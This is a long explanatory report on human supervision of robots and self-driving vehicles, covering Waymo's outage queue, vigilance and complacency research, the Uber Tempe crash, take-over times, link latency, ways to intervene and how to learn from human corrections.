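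Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. Waymo's main remedy was to send vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer checks. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

A vehicle that asks for help during an outage waits a long time and blocks other traffic, so there is a good case for asking less often. But a dark junction with a police officer waving cars through is harder to judge than a working traffic light, so a vehicle that doesn't ask may be more likely to make a mistake. Waymo didn't publish how many requests there were, how long the waits lasted or how many assistants were on duty, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was short of people or managed the queue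 badly.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the way requests for help were queued was to blame. He had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he warned that these can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five are stuck in a row, answering the last one first achieves nothing, so the software has to treat them as one traffic jam instead of five separate requests.

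Smith also argues that a vehicle may not deserve its classification as level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation if it waits for help by pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not. On this view, Waymo needed vehicles that could get out of the way without help, however many assistants it had.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman called the outage "a shot across the bow" and said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Cummings, whose research on waiting times began with drones, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations. Both wanted companies to get extra permits once their fleets passed a certain size. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was investigating the outage and drafting rules for remote drivers.

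An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, and information about power cuts would resolve only some of the vehicles' requests for help. A company can also limit the queue of requests by running fewer vehicles. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre.

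Backup staff would help, but covering the worst case with people alone would be expensive. In the worked example, giving 18,000 one-minute answers an hour would take at least 300 assistants. At the normal rate of 1,500 requests an hour, they would be idle for more than 90% of their shift.

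## Why a supervisor's attention falls

Backup assistants who sit idle for 90% of a shift would shorten the queue for help, but they might respond less well when a call came. Long periods with little to do are one reason supervisors miss faults or handle them badly. There are at least three others, and people often confuse these causes because they can all lead to the same accident.

| | Cause | Visible sign | Typical error |
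|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long watch for rare signals | Slower responses and fewer reports as the watch goes on | She misses a fault that is on the screen in front of her |
| Complacency | A robot that is nearly always right, usually combined with other work | She checks less often than the robot's reliability warrants | She never looks at the evidence of the fault |
| Being out of the loop | The robot chooses and acts, and she sees only the results | She can't explain what the robot is doing or predict its next step | She notices the fault but misunderstands it or decides too slowly |
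| Loss of skill | Months without practice | Hesitant or clumsy handling | She makes the right decision but carries it out badly |

"Out of the loop" here describes what the supervisor knows, not whether the robot waits for her approval.

Suppose a supervisor is overseeing a robot that inspects pumps. If she looks straight at a leaking seal after 40 minutes of watching pictures and doesn't react, she is showing a vigilance decrement. If the robot has read 2,000 gauges correctly and she has started answering email instead of opening its pictures, she is complacent. If it reports that it has closed a valve and she can't work out why, she is out of the loop. If she has to drive it down a staircase for the first time since her training, she may damage it because she has lost the skill.

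### Long watches and rare signals

In the Second World War, British aircrew used radar to search for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more signals as the flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his "clock test", volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in regular steps, and reported when it occasionally made a double step. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

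Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on how well people were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference.

The effect of watching several displays at once is less clear. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. A supervisor whose results stay level all day may therefore be missing a steady share of the faults.

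### Unable to see a fault, or reluctant to report it

A supervisor who reports fewer faults than before may have become worse at telling faulty pumps from healthy ones, or she may tell them apart as well as ever but want to be surer before reporting a fault. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting both hits (faulty pumps that she reports) and false alarms (healthy pumps that she reports as faulty).

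The theory assumes that each picture gives her an impression of how faulty the pump looks. Faulty pumps look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how bad a pump has to look before she reports it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If H is the share of faulty pumps she reports, F is the share of healthy pumps she reports, and both groups vary equally, then

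d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here is how the two explanations might look after an hour:

| | Faulty pumps reported | Healthy pumps reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| If she has become worse at telling them apart | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| If she has become reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

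A supervisor can miss the same number of faults because she can't tell a faulty pump from a working one or because she is reluctant to report a fault. If she can't tell the pumps apart, she needs a clearer picture or a rest. A reluctant supervisor needs a reason to speak up, such as a promise that nobody will blame her for a false alarm.

Rare faults encourage reluctance because "no fault" is nearly always the right answer. If a share p of the pumps is faulty, the criterion that minimises the cost of her errors is

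c = (1 / d′) × ln [ (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

Suppose 2% of the pumps are faulty, d′ is 2, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The best value of c is then about 1.95. Out of 1,000 pumps, the supervisor would report only 3 of the 20 faulty ones and raise one or two false alarms, making about 18 errors in all. With c at 0, she would catch 17 faults but raise about 156 false alarms, so she makes fewer errors by reporting very few pumps. But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best value of c is 0, and a supervisor who tries to be right as often as possible will report far too few faults.

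People seem to become less willing to report a signal when it is rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people looked for an oversized disc that appeared in 2% to 36% of displays. The rarer the disc was, the less often people reported it, whether or not it was there. They also became more reluctant to report it during the watch, but their ability to tell whether it was there didn't fall. An analysis of 30 earlier studies suggests that people start by overestimating how common signals are, then make fewer reports as they learn the true rate.

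Researchers still disagree about how much of the vigilance decrement is reluctance to report a target. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that reluctance often explained the whole decline. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that sensitivity usually fell as well. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. Growing reluctance then reduces only the hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. When they added decoys that resembled the target and compared responses to targets and decoys alone, the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Others replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the evidence. Klein and Feltmate agree, and conclude that some of the measured loss is an artefact but that it would be wrong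 to dismiss all of it.

People may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both hits and false alarms. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence that sensitivity fell, people became more reluctant to report a signal, and such lapses became more common. When another group applied their method to a large earlier study, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Lapses are probably at least as important at work as in the laboratory, because someone supervising a robot can leave the desk or pick up a phone. Making the picture sharper doesn't help during a lapse.

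### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those with changing reliability.

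People caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. Complacency differs in this way from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people have nothing else to do. A supervisor who checks one robot carefully may become complacent when she has six.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't cure it. It reports the same of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because a decision aid didn't mention it, or follow the aid's bad advice. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Having a second assistant confirm the first one's answer to a robotaxi may therefore add less safety than it appears to, particularly if both see the same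 suggestion from the vehicle.

A supervisor can miss a fault without being complacent, however. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone who divides her attention sensibly among several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To call her complacent, researchers have to show that she checked less often than she should have.

### Losing track while the machine acts

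In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem by having people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system (software that imitates a specialist's advice). The five conditions ranged from participants making every decision themselves to the software making them all. When the software failed, poor situation awareness was associated with slow decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because participants passively received decisions instead of working them out.

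In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and her colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. It also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. The inspection robot would make that change if it went from flagging a hot bearing to recommending that the pump be stopped.

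In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning challenged this trade-off after finding no sign of it in tests of licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues accepted that the study had found no effect, but denied that it was a proper test. The disagreement matters for robots because most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simpler laboratory tasks, while a robot supervisor may know her plant very well.

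### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, published *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers don't know how to automate. People must then watch the machine, which they do badly, and take over when it fails, which is often harder than the original job. The machine also does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that systems that rarely need human help may need the most spending on training.

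Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of people who supervise robots, a supervisor may still be able to use the joystick after a year away from it but struggle to work out what has gone wrong.

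A supervisor doesn't have to watch a robot nearly as much if it calls for help, so this part of Bainbridge's argument applies less. It still applies when the robot is wrong but has a high confidence score, so it doesn't call. Her point about difficulty applies even more strongly, because each call is about a problem the software couldn't solve by itself.

How much practice supervisors get depends on how the work is organised. If a supervisor has only one robot, and an update cuts its calls from 20 a day to one a week, she will get very little practice. In a shared pool, the company can add vehicles when each one calls less often, so each assistant may answer as many calls as before. But assistants who answer questions all day don't practise driving a vehicle out of a flooded street, and they may still face a city-wide power cut only once in their careers.

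Frequent calls can also bias an assistant's answers. If robotaxis mostly send questions about school buses with their signals off, an assistant will usually be right to answer "No" and may come to need strong evidence before answering "Yes". This could explain the wrong answer in Austin, but nobody has published how often each answer is correct.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one employee behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) calls her the vehicle operator, but her job was to supervise, watching the road and the software and taking over in an emergency.

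The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, and detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

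Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the supervisor could take over. The car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the crash and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

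Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would not have depended on anyone's attention.

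The supervisor looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

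It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation fits better than a vigilance decrement. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, so her attention didn't simply fade as the trip went on. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Complacency may explain why watching a show felt safe to her, but she was also breaking a company rule she had learned in training.

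Uber had made such a failure more likely. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. A camera filmed each supervisor, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In about ten months, these checks caught 18 people breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

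The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's safety systems on, removed the one-second pause, put two people in each car and monitored their attentiveness in real time.

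### Remedies and the evidence for them

Good experimental evidence supports shorter watches as a remedy for the vigilance decrement. Besides Mackworth's results, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Uber recommended that its test drivers take a break every two and a half hours, but required one only after four and a half. Breaks don't reduce a supervisor's trust in a reliable robot, however, and whenever supervisors change, the new one has to learn what the robots are doing.

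Giving the supervisor an active task can help or harm, depending on the task. Endsley and Kiris's results support keeping her involved in the robot's decisions, for example by having her choose the next pump to inspect. The 1993 flight simulator experiment suggests avoiding unrelated work, because people became complacent only when they had other tasks. Uber's tablet duties were related to the driving, but they could still take the supervisor's eyes off the road, and the NTSB found that combining the two jobs had increased the demands on her.

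Adding test faults makes signals less rare. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In the pump example, adding 89 test faults to the 1,000 pictures would raise the share of faulty pumps from 2% to 10%. If the supervisor still tried to make as few errors as possible, she would report about 46% of faults instead of 17%, but her false alarm rate would rise from 0.2% to 1.8%. The experiments support the direction of this change, though the exact numbers depend on the theory's assumptions. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that people who train with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare. Test faults also let an employer measure how many faults the supervisor misses and give her the feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. But they have to look real, and the software must tell her that a fault was a test before she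 shuts down a healthy pump.

A display of the robot's uncertainty can help a supervisor decide when to look. Tove Helldin and her colleagues tested one in a driving simulator with 59 drivers in 2013. Drivers who saw the car's uncertainty took over faster when they needed to, but spent less time looking at the road. Looking away more is acceptable only if the display is accurate, because a display that shows high confidence when the robot is wrong could lead the supervisor to look away at the wrong time. In Tempe, the software changed its label for the pedestrian several times in about four seconds, which could have warned the supervisor that its classification was unreliable. Engineers would need to know how often labels change in harmless situations before using such changes to trigger an alarm.

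In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tried letting supervisors feel the automation's commands. A hidden person played the automation, using a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets and occasionally switching targets. The supervisor saw all three targets and pressed a key to show which one the cursor was following. In one condition, a bar connected the hidden person's joystick to a second one under the supervisor's hand, so she felt every command. In another she only watched the second joystick move, and in a third it stayed still. The joystick's position set the cursor's speed, so by feeling or seeing a command she could tell where the cursor was about to go.

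| | Time with the right target selected | Average delay in noticing a switch |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the commands | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| Watching the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Feeling the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

The only statistically significant difference was in accuracy, between feeling the joystick and watching it, so the study doesn't establish that feeling the commands is better than having no access to them. The study had only ten participants, all of whom had practised with the moving joystick beforehand. Some said watching it distracted them. Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the hidden person with real automation. Each trial lasted only 90 seconds, so they would also need much longer sessions to find out whether feeling the commands keeps a supervisor attentive.

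## Why intervention comes late, and what can be done

Even an attentive supervisor can intervene too late, because every step of an intervention takes time. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and give a command. The picture she watches has to cross the link to reach her, her command has to cross back, and the robot then needs time to respond. She prevents the harm only if

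t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(command) + t(link) + t(robot) < t(harm)

where t(link) covers both directions and t(harm) is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm itself.

### An arm one metre from an obstacle

Suppose a robot arm is 1 m from an obstacle and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s, so it will reach the obstacle in 2 seconds. The times below are assumed for a supervisor who is watching the screen.

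| Stage | Time | Distance the arm travels |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s | 0.50 m |
| Understand | 2.0 s | 1.00 m |
| Decide | 0.5 s | 0.25 m |
| Command | 0.5 s | 0.25 m |
| Link, both ways | 0.5 s | 0.25 m |
| Robot response | 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Total | 4.8 s | 2.40 m |

The arm hits the obstacle while the supervisor is still working out what is wrong. A perfect communication link would save only half a second. Even if she reacted to the first sign of trouble without taking time to understand it or decide what to do, she would need 2.3 seconds to stop the arm.

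The supervisor could stop the arm in time if it moved at less than about 0.2 m/s, or if she could see the problem coming from more than 2.4 m away. Otherwise the robot has to stop itself. If the arm's sensor detects the obstacle in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops 0.3 seconds later, it travels only 20 cm.

The same reasoning applies to stopping for people, limiting force on contact, staying out of closed areas and keeping balance. A supervisor can set these limits beforehand, but she can't enforce them by watching. She is more useful for problems that develop over tens of seconds or minutes, such as a robot searching the wrong corridor.

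### How long people take

Most measurements of human response time come from drivers of automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the car's request for help, or from the dangerous event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This covers the human stages of an intervention but not the car's response.

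Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over control, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Effect on average take-over time |
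|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Having more time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Having had their eyes closed | 1.19 s longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| Getting a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers who have more time use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow take-over can be a careful one. Fast take-overs can be dangerous, and some of the studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered violently. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly people took over, not how well.

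Average take-over times also don't show the slow responses that are most likely to end in a crash. Suppose take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If drivers have 7 seconds, more than twice the average, about 2% will still respond too late. With 10 seconds, about 0.3% will.

The slowest responses could be worse than reported, because the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't show how much time is safe. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), measured takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when the situation wasn't critical.

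Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

Remote supervisors probably need longer than drivers. A driver is already in the car, can feel it move and has the wheel in front of her. A remote supervisor may have to find the right robot and work out from a screen where it is. Even the experienced operator in Pagliara and colleagues' bolting trials, who had only one arm to watch, needed 3 to 10 seconds.

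Zhang and colleagues expect new types of alert to help drivers respond only slightly faster. They recommend preparing and training drivers, and giving them more time by building longer-range sensors or by letting vehicles warn one another.

### Delay on the link

Senator Markey also asked the seven self-driving vehicle companies about latency, the delay between an event or command at one end of a link and its arrival at the other. His office published these one-way figures, in milliseconds. A dash means the office gave no figure.

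| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It doesn't specify whether that latency is one-way or round-trip, which greatly affects how the companies compare.

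A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. With that much delay, a remote driver sees the road as it was 4 metres back, and her corrections arrive late. She may steer too far because she can't yet see the effect of her last movement. At 10 mph, the limit Tesla gives for its remote drivers, the car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Latency matters most for Tesla, but the company disclosed neither its average nor its worst-case latency.

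Latency matters much less when a person advises a stopped vehicle. Suppose the link takes 250 milliseconds each way and the person takes 5 seconds to read the scene and answer. The link accounts for only half a second of the 5.5-second wait, and the vehicle stays still throughout.

The assistant's answer can still be out of date when it arrives. In 5.5 seconds a pedestrian can walk more than 7 metres, enough to cross two lanes. So the vehicle has to check the road again with its own sensors before it moves, however fast the link is. It could also discard any answer based on a picture more than a few seconds old.

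A vehicle that keeps driving at 30 mph while it waits will travel about 74 metres before it receives the answer. Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. Any such limit would have to depend on whether the vehicle is moving.

### Stop, slow, redirect, correct or take over

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. At level 1, the person interrupts the machine and decides only when it should resume. At level 2, she controls it in detail for a while or gives it a short command. At level 3, she temporarily changes its data, thresholds or rules, and has to predict the effect.

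The higher levels involve more planning. Level 4 is a trial whose results the supervisor has to watch, level 5 takes effect only later, and level 6 affects several connected processes at once. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them. The levels also don't measure speed or risk, so the table below adds both, inferred from what each intervention involves.

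| Intervention | Closest level of effort | Speed | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | 1 | One button press | The robot may stop in a dangerous place |
| Slow down | 2 or 3 | One short command | The robot is still heading for the hazard |
| Redirect | 2 or 3 | Several seconds to choose a new destination | The new route may be worse |
| Correct the plan | 3 to 6 | Usually the slowest | The change may upset later tasks or other robots |
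| Take over | 2 | Seconds to gain control, then constant attention | She may make mistakes, and her other robots go unsupervised |

Taking control ranks below changing a rule because people can do it partly by routine. This reasoning makes sense for a driver who takes the wheel of her own car, but it is less convincing for a supervisor who hasn't driven a robot for months.

The quick interventions are most useful for gaining time. If the arm in the earlier example automatically slowed to 0.1 m/s when it came within a metre of an obstacle, the supervisor would have 10 seconds instead of 2. She could then find out what was wrong and choose between a new route and a new plan.

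People may also intervene late because stopping is disruptive. Herrmann points out that an emergency stop can force a long restart, so people tend to let a process continue even when they have doubts about it. A pause that keeps the system active in the background is less disruptive, and supervisors have less reason to hesitate if they can undo it in a second.

A temporary intervention also prevents the supervisor from leaving the automation off by mistake. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway entrances, where merging cars can trigger it unnecessarily, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time, then reactivates it and notifies the driver.

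A timer is suitable for restoring a safety function, but using one to restart movement could be dangerous. If a supervisor pauses a robot arm because a person is reaching into its workspace, the arm shouldn't move again until someone confirms that the person has gone, even if a 30-second timer has run out.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the safest response for an arm on a factory floor, but a drone that stops may fall, and a car may stop on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire engine. A legged robot that loses motor power on a staircase can fall on whoever is below it. An arm that holds a heavy part has to keep its grip after it stops moving, so a stop button that cuts power to the gripper could cause an accident by making the arm drop the part.

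Designers must therefore define a safe stop in advance for each robot and situation. For a road vehicle, the aim is a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier. Braking to a halt immediately could leave the vehicle just past a blind bend, so it has to detect that it can't continue, keep enough sensing, steering, braking and power to reach a safer place, and stay there until it is safe to leave.

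It also has to do this without its supervisor's help, because it may be stopping due to a lost link. Markey's office points out that the companies' plan for the vehicle to pull over assumes it can get off the road without guidance.

The assumption is weakest when the vehicle has requested help because it can't locate the road. If floodwater covers the lane markings and the link then fails, the vehicle may not be able to find the roadside either. Its best option may be to stop in the lane with its hazard lights on. The risk is minimal only compared with driving on, so the company also needs a way to get a person to the vehicle quickly.

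### Stepping in too early

A supervisor who worries about being late may intervene when the robot doesn't need her. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. In each tunnel they could intervene once, by giving the robot a waypoint to drive to.

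Everyone saw the same recorded run, in which the robot eventually failed at a point the researchers had designed. The researchers counted an intervention as early if it came before the robot had been stuck there for 10 seconds, and late if it came after. They then continued the simulation from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot covered.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone, but not significantly more after help from novices.

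The quality of the help mattered as well as its timing. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates directed the robot into a narrow passage without recognising that it would struggle there. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced people (6.8), while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Eight participants didn't complete these ratings.

In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made good progress until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake, probably because the robot didn't look stuck.

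Five experienced people are too few to describe experts in general. The statistical analysis also seems to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. In these tunnels, waiting only delayed the robot. If it had been sliding towards a shaft, the novices would have been right to react early.

### When human help made a difference

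Robinson, Williams and colleagues tested the value of intervention with real robots in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). Two expert operators ran twelve half-hour searches with three or four robots on a course in Brisbane. In half of the searches, the operator could redirect or drive the robots. In the rest, he could only confirm the objects they reported, while safety observers stood ready to stop a robot before it caused damage.

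Each course contained 16 objects to find:

| Pair of missions | Found with an operator directing | Found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 and 81 objects found out of 96. The missions without direction add up to 79, apparently because the published total of 81 includes two objects found after time ran out.

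Most of the advantage came from missions 5 and 6, where a new obstacle had left only a narrow gap. The robots couldn't easily reach the ground beyond it alone, but they got through with an operator's help. In three of the other pairs, both arrangements found the same number of objects. The operators drove the robots for only about two minutes per mission on average, so a few well-chosen interventions seem to have produced most of the benefit.

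Operators also took longer to look at a new report when they were directing the robots, an average of 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. They rated the work as more demanding, too. In the last pair, the robots working alone found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner.

The order of the missions may explain part of the difference in reviewing time. Each operator first directed the robots and then watched them search the same course on their own, so he had already seen where the objects were. There were two safety incidents in the directed missions and three in the others, too small a difference to show which was safer.

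After watching the robots work alone, one operator concluded that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in, though he still thought he could have saved time in places. *I call shotgun!*, a study of more than 100 novices with a search robot, similarly found that performance was best when the robot drove and the person concentrated on the search, giving only occasional directions.

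A supervisor might have a clear reason to intervene when the robot is heading for damage it can't undo, or when it has stopped making progress and its usual recovery has failed. One participant in Jiang and colleagues' study waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. A rule like this is reasonable where waiting is safe, and engineers can set the waiting time from records of how long successful recoveries take.

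### Turning corrections into training data

A correction can also help the robot avoid the same mistake in future. Many robots learn by copying recorded demonstrations, often made while a person drives the robot. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the gripper drifts slightly off an object, the robot may reach a position that no demonstration covers. It then has no good action to copy, and its errors can build up.

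A person who takes over at that point supplies the missing example, because her correction starts from a mistake the robot made and shows how to recover from it. DAgger, a training method published in 2011, collects such examples by asking an expert what to do in the situations the robot reaches by itself.

Before engineers retrain the robot on a correction, they need a record of who was in control at each moment. Suppose a robot arm knocks a cup towards the edge of a table, and a person takes over and puts the cup on the shelf. The last camera picture shows a success, and if the software credits every action before it, the robot will learn that knocking the cup is part of a good way to shelve it.

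A numerical example makes the error clearer. Let V be the robot's chance of finishing the job without help. Suppose V is 0.8 before the knock and 0.1 after it. Robot learning uses a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the robot would typically do in the same situation. Here it is

0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7

so training makes the knock less likely. If the software instead counts the rescued job as a success, with a value of 1, it gets

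1 − 0.8 = +0.2

and training makes the knock more likely. To prevent this, the software should end the robot's own attempt at the takeover, give it no credit for what the person achieved, and store her movements separately as a demonstration.

The software also has to look back far enough to find the mistake. With the times assumed for the arm, 4.5 seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the arrival of the supervisor's command. By then the robot may have begun a sensible recovery, and penalizing its last movement before the takeover would teach it to avoid the recovery instead of the mistake. An accurate estimate of V for every moment can show when the robot's chances of success fell.

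Needless interventions make the training data harder to interpret. Suppose that in 100 attempts a robot finishes 60 jobs alone, people take over and finish 30, and 10 fail. The success rate is 90% with help, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 90% without help, because nobody knows how many of the 30 jobs the robot would have finished alone. If the software treats all 30 takeovers as failures, it may penalise good behaviour that made a nervous supervisor step in.

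Jiang and colleagues used a simulator, so they could compare each intervention with what the robot would have done alone. In real work, the supervisor's reason for stepping in is often the best evidence available. Herrmann recommends recording it each time. If people keep making the same correction, the system probably needs a permanent change. That change can affect everyone who uses the system, so Herrmann advises involving human experts before completing it.

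## What makes supervision effective, and what the law requires

A record of interventions shows what a supervisor did, but not whether she could have prevented an accident. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions, all of which are necessary for supervision to be effective. The supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to use that power well, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the job.

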